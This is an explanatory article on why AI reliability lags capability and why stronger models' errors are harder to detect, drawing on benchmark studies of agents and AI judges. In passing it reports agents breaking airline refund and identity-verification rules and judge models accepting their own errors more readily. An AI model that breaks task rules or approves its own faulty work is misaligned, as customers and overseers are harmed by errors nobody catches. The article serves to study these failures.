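# How capability and reliability diverge in AI systems, and why stronger systems can be harder to check

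## Capability, reliability and the chance of catching an error

People who use artificial intelligence (AI) systems depend on some kind of check to find the systems' mistakes. As the systems improve, they make fewer mistakes, but they may not become equally dependable, and the remaining mistakes may be harder to find. A system that makes few mistakes can let as many through as one that makes many, if its mistakes are harder to notice. This concern applies mainly to large language models, which generate text and computer code, and to agents, which are AI systems that use tools to take actions over many steps, such as editing files or issuing refunds.

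### Capability and reliability

Capability is what a system can do at its best or on average. *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) defines it as the range of tasks a system can perform and how competently it performs them. Developers usually report it as accuracy on a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with known answers. Capability is uneven across tasks. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) described leading systems that answered expert-level science questions yet struggled to count the objects in an image.

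Reliability is how consistently, robustly and predictably a system performs, and how severe its failures are. Under the engineering definition in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026), a system is reliable if it keeps doing its intended job for a set time under a specified range of conditions, and if there is evidence that it does. That evidence lapses when the model, its instructions or its tools change. Pan, Hong and Xie give the example of a maintenance assistant that retrieves an out-of-date procedure. The language model presents the procedure as current, the technician accepts it, and the repair goes wrong although no single component appears to have failed. A benchmark score for the language model would not reveal this problem.

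Two systems with the same accuracy can differ greatly in reliability. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) compares an agent that always succeeds on the same 60% of tasks with an agent that has a 60% chance of success on every task. An operator can learn which tasks not to give the first agent, but the second may fail on any task. The paper also imagines two file-management agents, both 80% accurate, one of which sometimes misnames a folder while the other has permanently deleted shared documents. In *New Paper*, their summary of the work for general readers, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan write that accuracy concerns how often a system fails, while reliability concerns the nature of those failures.

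Reliability needs a separate name from capability because two imperfect systems with equal scores can still fail in very different ways, and the score does not show how each one fails. One could object that a capable enough system will be reliable anyway. Rabanser and colleagues accept this for a system that is always right, since such a system is also perfectly consistent.

### Verification and verifiability

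Verification is any check, by a person, another AI or a program, of whether an output or action is correct. A check covers less than people tend to assume. *Trust, but verify, audit and attribute* (2026), a framework for checking AI-produced research, distinguishes between the claim an author makes, the artefact a tool runs and the verdict the tool returns. For example, the script behind a paper's statistical result may run correctly and return "p < 0.05" while using a different subset of the data from the one the paper describes. The verdict is then correct for the data the script used, but it doesn't verify the paper's claim.

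Checking also has no obvious stopping point. Wilkins (2026), in *AI Is Still So Riddled With Errors*, quotes Karen Feigh, a professor of cognitive engineering at the Georgia Institute of Technology, on this problem. People generally know when something they are making is finished, but a checker cannot tell in advance whether there is an error, where to look or what to look for. According to *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs* (2026), readers cannot judge a scientific work's reliability from its surface, and each new reader who wants to verify it must reconstruct the argument again.

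Verifiability is how well a given checker, with given time and tools, can tell a system's correct outputs from its wrong ones. It depends on the checker as much as on the system. *Trust but Verify* (2026) describes one language model questioning another over several rounds before accepting or rejecting its answer. The questioning worked well on graduate-level chemistry and physics, where the verifying model had the relevant knowledge. On Humanity's Last Exam, a much harder set of questions, the accuracy of its verdicts fell to near chance.

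People's ability to check a system can also change while the system stays the same. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) models an organisation whose staff review work with the help of an automated checker. With the best checker in the paper's illustration, the organisation catches 99.3% of errors. It also stops paying for routine practice, so when the checker first fails, its staff catch only 21.5%. With a weaker checker, they would have stayed in practice and caught 75.0%. These figures come from a model, but the paper also cites an observational study of colonoscopy that fits the pattern. After clinics introduced AI assistance, the share of unassisted examinations in which doctors found a precancerous growth fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The fall could be due to loss of skill or a change in the mix of patients, and the study cannot separate the two.

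*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) gives the cost of verifying a task as *wt/S*, where *t* is how long the outcome takes to become known, *S* is the checker's experience and *w* is the price of the checker's time. A compiler exposes some programming errors in milliseconds, whereas a bad venture investment may take years to become apparent. Experience shortens the wait because an expert can foresee the outcome. But *w* rises with *S*, and if it rises proportionally faster than *S*, the expert costs more despite being quicker.

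Parts of a single output can also differ in how easy they are to check. In *Position*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) describe a senior engineer who uses an AI assistant for code review. She can check its statements about a software library against the documentation, but she has no such source for its judgement that a design strikes the right balance between speed and readability.

### A formula for undetected harm

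A simple formula brings these quantities together. Suppose people give a system *N* tasks and it gets a share *a* of them right. It then makes *N*(1 − *a*) errors. Reviewers look at a share *r* of the outputs (the review rate) and catch a share *d* of the errors in what they look at (the detection rate). Their checks catch *rd* of all errors, which leaves 1 − *rd* to slip through. If a missed error costs *C* on average, the expected undetected harm is

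**H = N(1 − a)(1 − rd)C**

The middle part, (1 − *a*)(1 − *rd*), is the undetected error rate, the share of all outputs that are wrong but are accepted as correct.

Here is an example with invented numbers, in which someone reviews every output (*r* = 1).

| Per 1,000 tasks | 80% accurate, 80% of errors caught | 95% accurate, 20% of errors caught |
|---|---|---|
| Errors made | 200 | 50 |
| Errors caught | 160 | 10 |
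| Errors missed | 40 | 40 |

With both systems, errors go undetected in 4% of tasks. But in 1,000 tasks, reviewers find 160 errors from the less accurate system and only 10 from the more accurate one, so anyone who judges by the errors found would think the improvement enormous. The more accurate system might well be used for ten times as many tasks, in which case reviewers would miss 400 errors instead of 40.

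If reviewers check only half the outputs, the undetected error rate of the 80% accurate system triples, from 4% to 12%. The rate for the 95% accurate system rises only from 4% to 4.5%, because reviewers caught few of its errors even when they checked every output.

The formula treats every caught error as permanently repaired, whereas *A Mathematical Theory of Discursive Networks* (Gutiérrez, 2025) models repair, new fabrication and outside detection as separate processes. The formula also ignores false alarms, and a checker can raise *d* just by flagging errors more readily. In Gan and Gan's model, raising the false-alarm rate from 5% to 20% increases detection from 21.5% to 50.6% at the moment the automated checker fails, with no gain in skill.

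The average cost *C* also has to be estimated carefully. Pan and colleagues treat risk as a similar product, the probability of a violation times its expected severity, and warn that most failures of AI agents are harmless while a few are catastrophic. An average over such failures depends heavily on rare events that a short record may not contain.

### Where the four routes enter

Capability and dependable results can come apart by four routes, and each acts on a different part of the formula.

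Fluent writing is coherent and polished, whether or not its content is true. Fluency lowers *d* because readers who rely on clumsy wording or self-contradiction to spot errors no longer have those signs.

A system's confidence affects which outputs people review and how carefully. The formula assumes that reviewers are equally likely to check right and wrong outputs, but in practice people often check the answers a system seems least sure of. If they check the least confident fifth and it contains half of all errors, the effective review rate for errors is 50%, compared with 20% if they picked at random. If the system is most confident where it is wrong, the effective rate drops below 20%, and reviewers may look only quickly at the confident errors they do check.

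Autonomy, meaning how much an agent does without a person approving or inspecting its steps, lowers *r*. Rabanser and colleagues call the human who approves a coding assistant's suggestions a "reliability backstop". A customer-service agent that issues refunds unattended has no such backstop, so its errors take effect at once. Autonomy also raises *N*, because an agent that runs without supervision can do more work than people had time to supervise.

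Consequence covers how much harm an undetected error does, how far the harm spreads and whether anyone can undo it. It raises *C*. High stakes multiply the harm from any errors the other three routes let through, but they don't themselves hide errors. A misplaced decimal point is as hard to see in a recipe as in a prescription, and the prescription may well be read more closely.

The factors also influence one another. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (2026) raises the possibility that people will stop fact-checking once AI is accurate often enough, in which case a rise in *a* would lower *r*. With the numbers above, going from 80% accuracy with full review to 95% accuracy with no review raises the undetected error rate from 4% to 5%. Handing the review to another AI could restore *r* cheaply but might lower *d*. *Three Ceilings* (2026), an economic analysis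 of expert services, cites studies in which more capable models made more similar mistakes, so an AI reviewer may miss the same errors as the AI author.

### Two claims to keep apart

Errors can become harder to catch as systems improve (a claim about *d*) without total undetected harm rising (a claim about *H*). People who worry about capable but unreliable AI often run the two claims together.

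In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had language models judge one another's solutions to problems with known answers, and measured how often each judge rejected a wrong solution, which is the detection rate *d*. On mathematics, one judge rejected 68% of the wrong solutions from a weak model and 17% of those from a stronger one. With full review, the formula gives missed-error rates of 32% and 83%, so the stronger model's errors are missed about 2.6 times as often. The first claim therefore holds for this judge and these models, though all of them are well behind the models of late 2026. Whether more errors get through in total also depends on accuracy. At those detection rates, fewer errors would get through if the stronger model made less than about 39% as many as the weaker one. Zhou and colleagues also found that models better at solving problems were generally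 better judges, so *d* need not keep falling if the checkers improve too.

A system's rate of undetected errors cannot exceed its total error rate. If a system is 99% accurate and none of its errors can be caught, 1% of its outputs are undetected errors, a quarter of the rate in the worked example. The second claim can also be true without the first. Undetected harm grows if the detection rate stays the same but people give AI far more work, or more dangerous work.

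Catalini and colleagues make an economic case for the second claim. In their model, computing power keeps lowering the cost of automating a task, while human time and experience limit how far the cost of verifying it can fall. Firms then find it profitable to deploy agents whose work they cannot afford to check, and the harm builds up unnoticed. The conclusion depends on how the two costs change in practice and on whether better tools can make checking cheap as well.

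Testing the two claims requires different evidence. For the first, researchers can give checkers wrong outputs from weak and strong systems in a laboratory and count how many they catch. Testing the second requires *N* and *C* from real use, but Pan and colleagues note that records of AI failures seldom include how much work the systems did. Their example is 479 events in which a self-driving car left autonomous mode during tests in California between 2017 and 2019. Ranking the manufacturers by number of events gives a different order from ranking them by events per mile. For AI agents, the equivalent of mileage would be hours of work or the number of actions taken. Without such a figure, a growing list of incidents could mean that the systems are getting worse or that people are using them more.

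## Measuring reliability separately from capability

Published measures of capability usually give the share of tasks a model solves in a single attempt, but some summaries use more favorable figures. According to Arachne's magazine essay *AI's Reliability Gap*, the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number, uses each model's highest score on each benchmark. That is a reasonable way to track peak performance, but someone deciding whether to give work to an agent also needs to know whether it would succeed again on the same task, or on the same task worded differently.

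### Repeated attempts

Two common scores use repeated attempts at the same task. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds, and pass^k ("pass hat k") is the chance that all of them do. Yao and colleagues introduced pass^k in 2024 with τ-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer service. If an agent succeeds with probability *p* each time, and the attempts are independent, then

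**pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k** and **pass^k = p^k**

With *p* = 0.8 and *k* = 5, pass@5 is 99.97% and pass^5 is 32.8%.

Rabanser and colleagues use a third score, outcome consistency, which is (2*p* − 1)² for each task, averaged over all tasks. It equals 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. At *p* = 0.8 it is 0.36.

The table applies these scores to the predictable and erratic agents described earlier. Here, the predictable agent always solves the same four in five tasks, while the erratic one has an 80% chance of solving each task.

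| | Predictable agent | Erratic agent |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| pass@5 | 80% | 99.97% |
| pass^5 | 80% | 32.8% |
| Outcome consistency | 1 | 0.36 |

A programmer who can test five attempts automatically and keep one that works should prefer the erratic agent. If an airline lets an agent issue refunds unattended, it should prefer the predictable one, because staff can handle the requests that agent always gets wrong.

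Comparing accuracy with pass^k shows whether an agent tends to fail the same tasks repeatedly or is about equally likely to fail any task. Arachne reports that on a banking version of τ-bench, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved about 37% of tasks on a single attempt and about 21% on all four of four attempts. With a 37% chance on every task, it would have managed four out of four only 2% of the time, so it must have failed many of the same tasks repeatedly. On TaxBench, a set of real tax tasks, GPT-5.5 Pro scored about 78% on single attempts and 29% on five out of five. A 78% chance on every question would produce that result, which suggests that its failures were spread across the questions, unless the benchmark's makers calculated one figure from the other.

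The vendor Toloka tested 18 models on routine office tasks in *Agents don't have a capability problem. They have a comprehension problem*, and the results look more like the banking result. The best model, again GPT-5.5, succeeded five times out of five on 52% of tasks and reached only about 60% on the most generous scoring. Agents are therefore more erratic on some kinds of work than others, which a single accuracy figure would not show.

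### How the Princeton study measured reliability

Rabanser and colleagues, at Princeton University, went well beyond repeated attempts. They looked at how engineers in aviation, nuclear power and other safety-critical industries think about reliability, and found four concerns that recur under different names:

- Consistency is whether a system behaves the same way under the same conditions. US aviation rules, for example, require flight-critical software to run deterministically.
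- Robustness is whether it keeps working when conditions get worse.
- Predictability is whether it can tell when it is likely to fail.
- Safety, in the narrow sense used here, is whether the harm from its failures stays within limits. Aviation regulators aim for no more than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours.

The researchers turned these into twelve metrics and used two benchmarks to test 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026. GAIA has 165 questions that are easy for people but require an agent to browse the web, read files and reason over several steps. In the airline part of τ-bench, the agent talks to a simulated customer and changes bookings or issues refunds, and a program then compares the resulting database with the correct one. Other researchers had found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, so the study used the other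 26.

Each agent attempted each task five times. The researchers set the model's temperature, which controls how randomly it chooses words, to zero where they could. The remaining variation came from sources such as rounding differences on busy servers. They then repeated the tasks under three kinds of disturbance. First, they had GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, rewrite each instruction in five ways, adding the typos, abbreviations and sentence fragments of real users. Second, they injected faults such as timeouts and server errors into the agent's tool calls with probability 0.2. Third, they changed the format of the data, for example by writing a departure time of 14:00:00 as 2:00 PM or renaming the field "flight_number" to "flightNumber".

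Robustness is the agent's accuracy under a disturbance divided by its ordinary accuracy, capped at 1. An agent whose accuracy drops from 80% to 60% scores 0.75. The overall reliability score is the plain average of consistency, predictability and robustness. It excludes safety because a good average could hide a rare disaster.

The main finding was that two years of large accuracy gains had brought only small gains in reliability. Reliability rose moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA. All three developers' models followed much the same pattern.

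### Consistency

Agents that could solve a task often failed it on another attempt. Outcome consistency scores on GAIA range from 0.58 to 0.84, according to Princeton's *Benchmark* page for GAIA, part of the study's online dashboard. GPT-5.5 scored 0.60, and it answered 62.8% of the questions correctly, according to Princeton's *Agent* page for that model. A question scores 0.36 if its five runs split four to one and 0.04 if they split three to two, so an average of 0.60 means that between 42% and 62% of the questions had mixed results.

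In their earlier post for general readers, Rabanser and colleagues gave a lower range of 30% to 75%, but their formula mistakenly gave a score of zero to any task on which the runs didn't all have the same result. Four successes out of five therefore counted as no better than an even split. Four outside readers noticed the mistake, and the final version of the paper uses the corrected formula.

The study also found that small models were often at least as consistent as large ones. The researchers suggest that larger models vary more from run to run because they have more ways to approach a task. On GAIA, the least accurate agent got 12.9% of questions right and Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash got 79.2% right, but both had an outcome consistency of 0.84.

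This comparison makes the weak agent look better than it should, because its score came mostly from failing the same questions every time. The formula guarantees a fairly high score to any agent that nearly always fails. An agent with 12.9% accuracy cannot have an outcome consistency below 0.55, whereas one with 50% accuracy could score zero. The newest models also fit the pattern less well. In the averages over both benchmarks in Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the four most accurate agents have outcome consistency between 0.81 and 0.87, and none of the other eleven scores above 0.80.

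Small models still do well on the other parts of consistency, which concern how an agent gets to its answer. One metric compares the mix of actions in different runs, and another counts how many changes would turn one run's sequence of actions into another's. Agents on GAIA scored 0.71 to 0.90 for the mix but 0.53 to 0.79 for the order. They chose similar actions each time but took them in a different order, which makes it harder to audit the agent or undo its changes. Time and cost also varied. GPT-5.5 scored 0.61 for steady use of resources, which corresponds to a typical spread of about half the average.

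Whether this variation matters depends on the task. Reaching the right answer by a different route may be harmless, and a brainstorming tool that always produced the same ideas would be useless. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that users leave out metrics that do not suit their purpose.

### Faults and rewording

Rewording an instruction reduced accuracy more than tool failures did. On GAIA, the median agent kept all of its accuracy when tools failed but only 82% of it when the question was reworded. Even the agent with the highest overall reliability kept only 77% after rewording, as its accuracy fell from 68.5% to about 53%. Changing the data format had little effect on most agents.

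Rewording did less harm on τ-bench than on GAIA. Rabanser and colleagues explain that an airline request allows only a few valid sequences of actions, so a slight misreading has limited consequences. On an open-ended GAIA question, a similar misreading can lead the agent to run a different web search and build its later steps on the wrong material.

However, the comparison between faults and rewording is uneven. In the paper's code outline for the fault test, the testing software retries a failed call up to three times, with a 30%, 50% and then 70% chance of recovery, so only about 2% of calls would return a fault to the agent. An agent that made 20 calls would encounter at least one fault in roughly a third of its tasks, whereas every reworded run had a reworded instruction. The near-perfect fault scores therefore show that agents cope with occasional glitches, but they are weak evidence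 of how agents would handle a longer outage.

Testing at several levels of disturbance would show developers how quickly performance falls as conditions worsen. Gupta (2026) proposes such a test in *ReliabilityBench*, with graded levels of both rewording and infrastructure failure. The Princeton study also leaves out other disturbances, such as increasing the amount of material an agent has to work through. Arachne describes a benchmark that does this, LOCA-Bench, on which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded on 96% of tasks with about 8,000 tokens (word fragments) of material and on 14.7% with 256,000.

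### Has reliability really fallen behind?

Readers can use the dashboard to compare successive models. The table's Google data comes from Princeton's *Provider* page, and its OpenAI data comes from two other Princeton pages, *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* and *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*.

| Models | Benchmark | Accuracy | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash to 3.5 Flash | GAIA | 46.7% to 79.2% | 0.74 to 0.84 |
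| Gemini 2.5 Pro to 3.1 Pro | GAIA | 52.5% to 76.2% | 0.78 to 0.82 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash to 3.5 Flash | τ-bench | 59.0% to 80.8% | 0.72 to 0.86 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro to 3.1 Pro | τ-bench | 71.8% to 82.1% | 0.81 to 0.86 |
| GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.5 | τ-bench | 60.3% to 79.5% | 0.81 to 0.89 |

Accuracy rose faster in every row, but the two scales are not directly comparable. Across the dashboard, average accuracy ranges from 16.7% to 80.0%, while reliability ranges only from 0.69 to 0.87. Robustness makes up a third of the reliability score, and nearly every agent's robustness is already close to 1, so that third has little room to rise.

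A fairer measure is the share of the remaining shortfall that each new model removed. On τ-bench, failures fell by 53% from Gemini 2.5 Flash to 3.5 Flash, and the gap between the reliability score and 1 fell by about 50%. From GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.5, failures fell by 48% and the gap by about 42%. Reliability nearly kept up with capability in these two cases. It clearly did not on GAIA, where failures halved from Gemini 2.5 Pro to 3.1 Pro but the reliability gap shrank by only about 18%. Princeton also reports that GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable on GAIA than their predecessors.

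The score can also miss improvements that users would care about, because outcome consistency is the same for a task the system always fails as for one it always solves. The dashboard's τ-bench figures are precise enough to separate the two cases. They are multiples of 1/78, which fits three runs of 26 tasks rather than the five runs the paper describes. If that is the setup, GPT-5.2 had the same outcome in all three runs on 20 tasks and GPT-5.5 on 21, so their consistency scores are close, at 0.795 and 0.829. But GPT-5.2 solved only 12 or 13 tasks every time, whereas GPT-5.5 solved 18 or 19. An airline would probably regard that as a large gain in dependability.

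The overall score also depends on how the researchers combined the metrics. Whether an agent succeeds or fails consistently counts for one-ninth of the score, the same as whether its costs are steady. Predictability counts for a third. It depends on the gap between the agent's stated confidence and the result, which shrinks automatically as an overconfident agent becomes more accurate. An agent that always claimed to be 90% sure would score 0.59 on predictability if it were right half the time and 0.83 if it were right 80% of the time, even though its stated confidence would be the same whether it was right or wrong. Some of the measured gain in reliability may therefore only reflect higher accuracy, in which case reliability lags further behind capability than the overall score suggests.

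The benchmarks are narrow. With 26 tasks, each task is worth almost four percentage points of accuracy, and faulty tasks can badly distort the results. Gemini 2.5 Pro's reliability score on the airline tasks was 0.74 with the faulty ones included and 0.81 without them, a larger difference than the one from upgrading to Gemini 3.1 Pro. On GAIA, the researchers found that agents could get the correct answers from a stored file or public websites, and had to block both. They also tested each benchmark with only one scaffold, the software that connects a model to its tools, and a different scaffold might produce a different reliability profile. The newest models in the study date from spring 2026, so it does not cover the strongest ones available at the end of the year.

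Rule-breaking is the clearest exception to slow progress. τ-bench's rules require an agent, for example, to verify a customer's identity and refund the right amount. Princeton's *Claude 3 Haiku on τ-bench (airline, clean)* shows that this small model from early 2024 broke at least one rule in 64% of runs, compared with 6% for GPT-5.5. Another language model judged the runs and may have made mistakes, but they would have to be very large to account for a tenfold fall. Wrong charges and refunds remained the most common violation, and the lower rate does not measure how severe the remaining violations are.

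Rabanser and colleagues think developers may have deliberately trained for rule-following and for realistic confidence, which also improved. They cannot confirm this because the companies keep their methods secret. If they are right, consistency may have improved slowly partly because developers put too little effort into it.

### What has changed since 2024

An influential earlier study, *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Lexin Zhou, Wout Schellaert and colleagues, *Nature*, 2024), reached a harsher conclusion. It compared older and newer models from the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families on tasks such as addition, anagrams and science questions. Models that were larger, or that developers had trained to follow instructions, gave more correct answers. But they also declined to answer less often, and they gave plausible wrong answers to many questions that earlier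 models had avoided. Human checkers often missed these errors. Even the strongest models made some mistakes on questions that people found easy, so no level of difficulty was free of errors. Larger models coped better with reworded questions, although some weak spots remained.

The Princeton results show reliability improving, though more slowly than accuracy, rather than declining in this way. Recent models also estimate more realistically how often they succeed. Models remain sensitive to wording, at least on open-ended tasks. The two studies also tested very different systems. The 2024 study asked models short questions and graded their answers, whereas the Princeton agents search the web, run code and change records, so they have more ways to recover from a mistake and to do damage.

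### Would enough capability make reliability redundant?

Rabanser and colleagues argue in an appendix that reliability will still need separate measurement as models improve. They concede that this would be unnecessary only for an agent that is always right, and say that current agents are far from that point and that benchmark designers will keep setting harder tasks.

The point about harder tasks is more persuasive for researchers than for businesses. An airline's refund requests don't get harder every year, so an agent could approach perfect accuracy on them long before it does on the latest benchmark. A highly accurate agent must also be consistent. At 80% accuracy, pass^5 can be as low as 32.8%, but at 99% it cannot be lower than 95%.

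High benchmark accuracy does not guarantee robustness. An agent can be right 99% of the time on a benchmark's wording and still do much worse when customers phrase their requests differently, because the benchmark does not include their phrasings. The accuracy figure also doesn't measure how severe the failures in the other 1% are. In their post, Rabanser and colleagues estimate that high-stakes autonomous work would need an accuracy of 99.9% to 99.999% before reliability stopped being a concern, and they doubt that agents built on language models are on course for it. They acknowledge that a straight-line projection of their own trend would reach perfect reliability within three years, but they don't believe it because they expect each tenfold reduction in unreliability to be about as hard as the one before.

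Progress on realistic work gives the sceptic some support. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) gave agents real paid freelance projects and measured how often their work was at least as good as a human professional's. In October 2025, the best agent met that standard on 2.5% of projects. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported a score of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2. One serious mistake can make a project unacceptable to a client, so agents could hardly have improved this much without becoming more dependable within each attempt.

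But the index doesn't measure whether an agent that completed a project well would do so again. Fable 5.2's pass^5 could be anywhere from 1.2%, if it has the same chance on every project, to 41.3%, if it always succeeds on the same ones.

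## Why the errors of fluent, stronger models are harder to spot

People who check an AI system's answer seldom have the correct answer to compare it with, so they look for signs of error, such as a contradiction or an arithmetic slip. As models improve, they make fewer mistakes of every kind, but the obvious ones seem to disappear first. A larger share of the remaining mistakes is then found in work that is coherent throughout.

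### Errors with no visible symptoms

Zhou and colleagues use a school probability problem as an example. Two people each pick a number at random from the first six primes (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13), and the task is to find the probability that the sum is even. The sum is even if both pick odd numbers, which happens in 25 of the 36 combinations, or if both pick 2, which happens in one. The answer is 26/36, or 13/18.

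Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, listed the cases correctly but then added them all, including those with an odd sum, and concluded that the probability was 1. The judge, Qwen2.5-72B, a larger model from the Chinese company Alibaba, flagged the contradiction, worked out the correct answer of 13/18 and rejected the solution. OpenAI's GPT-4o left out the case in which both people pick 2 and answered 25/36. The same judge accepted this solution as "logically sound and mathematically accurate", although it could solve the problem.

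The small model's mistake led to a visible contradiction, which gave the judge a reason to redo the calculation. GPT-4o left out a case, but this caused no visible contradiction. Every later step followed from the one before, so a judge that only followed the argument would find nothing wrong.

Zhou and colleagues had GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model, search 98,782 wrong solutions for contradictions, basic mathematical mistakes and missing final answers. Solutions from more capable models contained these surface errors less often. The real trend may be less steep, because GPT-4.1-mini may have missed subtle slips in well-organised work.

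Missing cases also occur in much harder mathematics. *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes an Olympiad-level proof in which Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro made a general claim but proved it for only one input. Human experts caught the gap, but an AI judge marked the step as correct.

People find it harder to notice a missing step in an explanation than a contradiction or an invented detail. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) showed 800 people recruited online one AI judgement each, with its reasoning, on whether the behaviour in an illustrated scenario was morally acceptable. The researchers planted errors in some of the explanations. Participants reported an error in 69% of the explanations with a contradiction, 66% of those with an invented detail and only 39% of those with a missing step. They also reported errors in 15.5% of the sound explanations,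 so some of the 39% were probably lucky guesses. Participants who missed an error trusted the system about as much as those who had read a sound explanation.

Six AI models given the same task caught 70% to 94% of the contradictions but only 30% to 68% of the omissions. Omissions were also the most common error in explanations these models wrote. However, some participants may have thought the missing steps too obvious to state, and moral questions don't have clear right answers. Checkers can also do better if they know what to look for. An AI checker caught 31% of omissions when given a general instruction to find errors, and 79%, with no more false alarms, when the instruction listed the possible types of error.

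### Detection rates for weaker and stronger models

Zhou and colleagues measured how much these differences matter for AI judges. They had 15 models attempt 4,444 problems from 12 benchmarks, 64 times each. The problems covered mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning in ordinary language. Each model then judged a sample of solutions from all 15, without seeing the correct answers.

In the mathematics example given earlier, Qwen2.5-72B detected 68% of the wrong solutions from Llama 3.1 8B but 17% of those from the stronger Qwen3-32B. Detection rates fell similarly for nearly all the judges and in all three subject areas.

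The break-even point of about 39% is the share of the weaker model's errors that are missed, 32%, divided by the share of the stronger model's errors that are missed, 83%. If the weaker model gets 40 problems in 100 wrong, about 13 errors are missed. The stronger model must get no more than 15 wrong to leave fewer missed errors.

The judge's approval also becomes less informative. Judges accepted most correct solutions, and nearly all of those written by a strong model. Suppose a judge accepts every correct solution. If the weaker model is right half the time, approval raises the chance that its solution is correct from 50% to 76%. If the stronger model is right 90% of the time, approval raises that chance only from 90% to about 92%.

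Checking therefore helped weaker models most. On a set of 181 math problems, Google's Gemma 2 27B was 10.3 percentage points more accurate than the smaller Gemma 2 9B. When GPT-4o filtered both models' solutions, the gap shrank to 2.5 points. The larger model was still more accurate, even though its errors were harder to detect.

Pandit and colleagues used somewhat newer models, though still not today's best, and had human experts label each step instead of relying on an answer key. The experts spent more than 500 hours labelling 1,860 steps in 200 solutions by OpenAI's GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. Claude Sonnet 4 was the weakest of the three, with only 4 fully correct solutions out of 72, and its errors were the easiest for all three models to catch. But the ranking did not follow capability exactly, because Gemini 2.5 Pro's errors were the hardest to catch even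 though GPT-5 produced more fully correct solutions.

The same study gives some grounds for optimism. GPT-5 was a good judge, averaging 86.5% across its accuracy on correct steps and its accuracy on incorrect ones. On nearly every problem, each model judged a larger share of its own steps correctly than it had got right when solving. That is a low bar, since a model that approved every step would match its own success rate, but clearing it means the models could find some of their errors on a second look, even in these difficult proofs.

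### Are stronger models simply failing on harder problems?

Problem difficulty cannot fully explain why detection rates fall as models get stronger. A strong model solves the easy problems, so most of its errors come from hard ones, where anyone's errors might be difficult to catch. To control for this, Zhou and colleagues compared the models only on problems that all 15 had got wrong at least once. They randomly selected one wrong solution per problem from each model, repeated the selection eight times and averaged the results. Detection still fell as the models got stronger.

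They also sorted the problems by how often the 15 models solved them. Judges recognised right solutions more often on easier problems, but how often they detected wrong ones had no consistent relationship with difficulty. This may be because the judges often solved the problem themselves and compared answers. On hard problems, they were more likely to get a wrong answer and reject a right solution because it didn't match. But a judge with a wrong answer will usually also reject a different wrong answer, so its detection rate doesn't necessarily fall.

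The study's two judges that reason at length before reaching a verdict did catch more errors on easier problems. They also caught fewer errors from stronger models, though the decline appears to have been milder than for the other judges. Leading models now generally reason in this way, so both effects probably apply in ordinary use. Strong models fail on harder problems, and their errors are harder to catch than a weaker model's even on the same problem.

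The drop from 68% to 17% could also be partly due to similarity between the judge and the model it judges. The 17% figure comes from one Qwen model judging another, and related models may miss the same errors. *Verification Mirage* (2026) tested six AI models that judged their own and one another's wrong answers to questions about medical images. All six accepted their own errors more readily than those of other models, even after the researchers adjusted for how lenient each judge was and how convincing each model's errors were. However, similarity can't easily explain why judges from several other families also did worse with stronger models.

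### Do explanations help people judge an answer?

An explanation can make an answer easier to check by exposing the faulty step, or harder to check by making the answer look well supported. Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Justified or Just Convincing?*, devised a score for telling these apart. A rater first judges an answer without its explanation. This sorts the answers into four groups, or cells:

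- wrong answers that the rater accepted (false positives, FP)
- wrong answers that the rater rejected (true negatives, TN)
- right answers that the rater rejected (false negatives, FN)
- right answers that the rater accepted (true positives, TP)

The rater then judges the answers with their explanations, and *v* is the share of correct verdicts in each cell. The balanced verifiability score is the average of the four:

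**v_bal = ¼(v_FP + v_TN + v_FN + v_TP)**

A rater who accepted every answer from a model that is 90% accurate would be right 90% of the time. On this score, the same rater gets 0 in both cells for wrong answers and 1 in both cells for right answers, for an average of 0.5, which is the level of chance.

One study compared seven models on five benchmarks, using 200 questions from each and three small AI models as raters. The more accurate models tended to score lower. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, the three least accurate models scored between 0.76 and 0.80 and the other four between 0.57 and 0.65. Nearly all of the loss came from the two categories for wrong answers.

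Zhu and colleagues conclude that verifiability does not follow from accuracy, although some models had both. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, for example, had the highest verifiability score of all on MATH500, a set of competition problems, and got 90.3% of the problems right. The comparison is also not purely one of size, because the study groups Qwen3 with the leading models even though the version tested has 8 billion parameters, about as many as the weaker models.

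Zhu and colleagues did not calculate the undetected error rate, but their data put limits on it. The table shows two contrasting cases, one from GSM8K and one from MMLU, a set of academic multiple-choice questions. The last column gives a range because they did not report how many wrong answers fell into each cell.

| Benchmark and model | Accuracy | v_FP | v_TN | Undetected errors, as a share of all answers |
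|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, Llama 3.1 8B | 77.9% | 0.595 | 0.764 | 5% to 9% |
| GSM8K, Qwen3-8B | 97.8% | 0.157 | 0.355 | 1% to 2% |
| MMLU, OLMo 2 7B | 56.3% | 0.479 | 0.844 | 7% to 23% |
| MMLU, Grok-4 | 71.6% | 0.073 | 0.198 | 23% to 26% |

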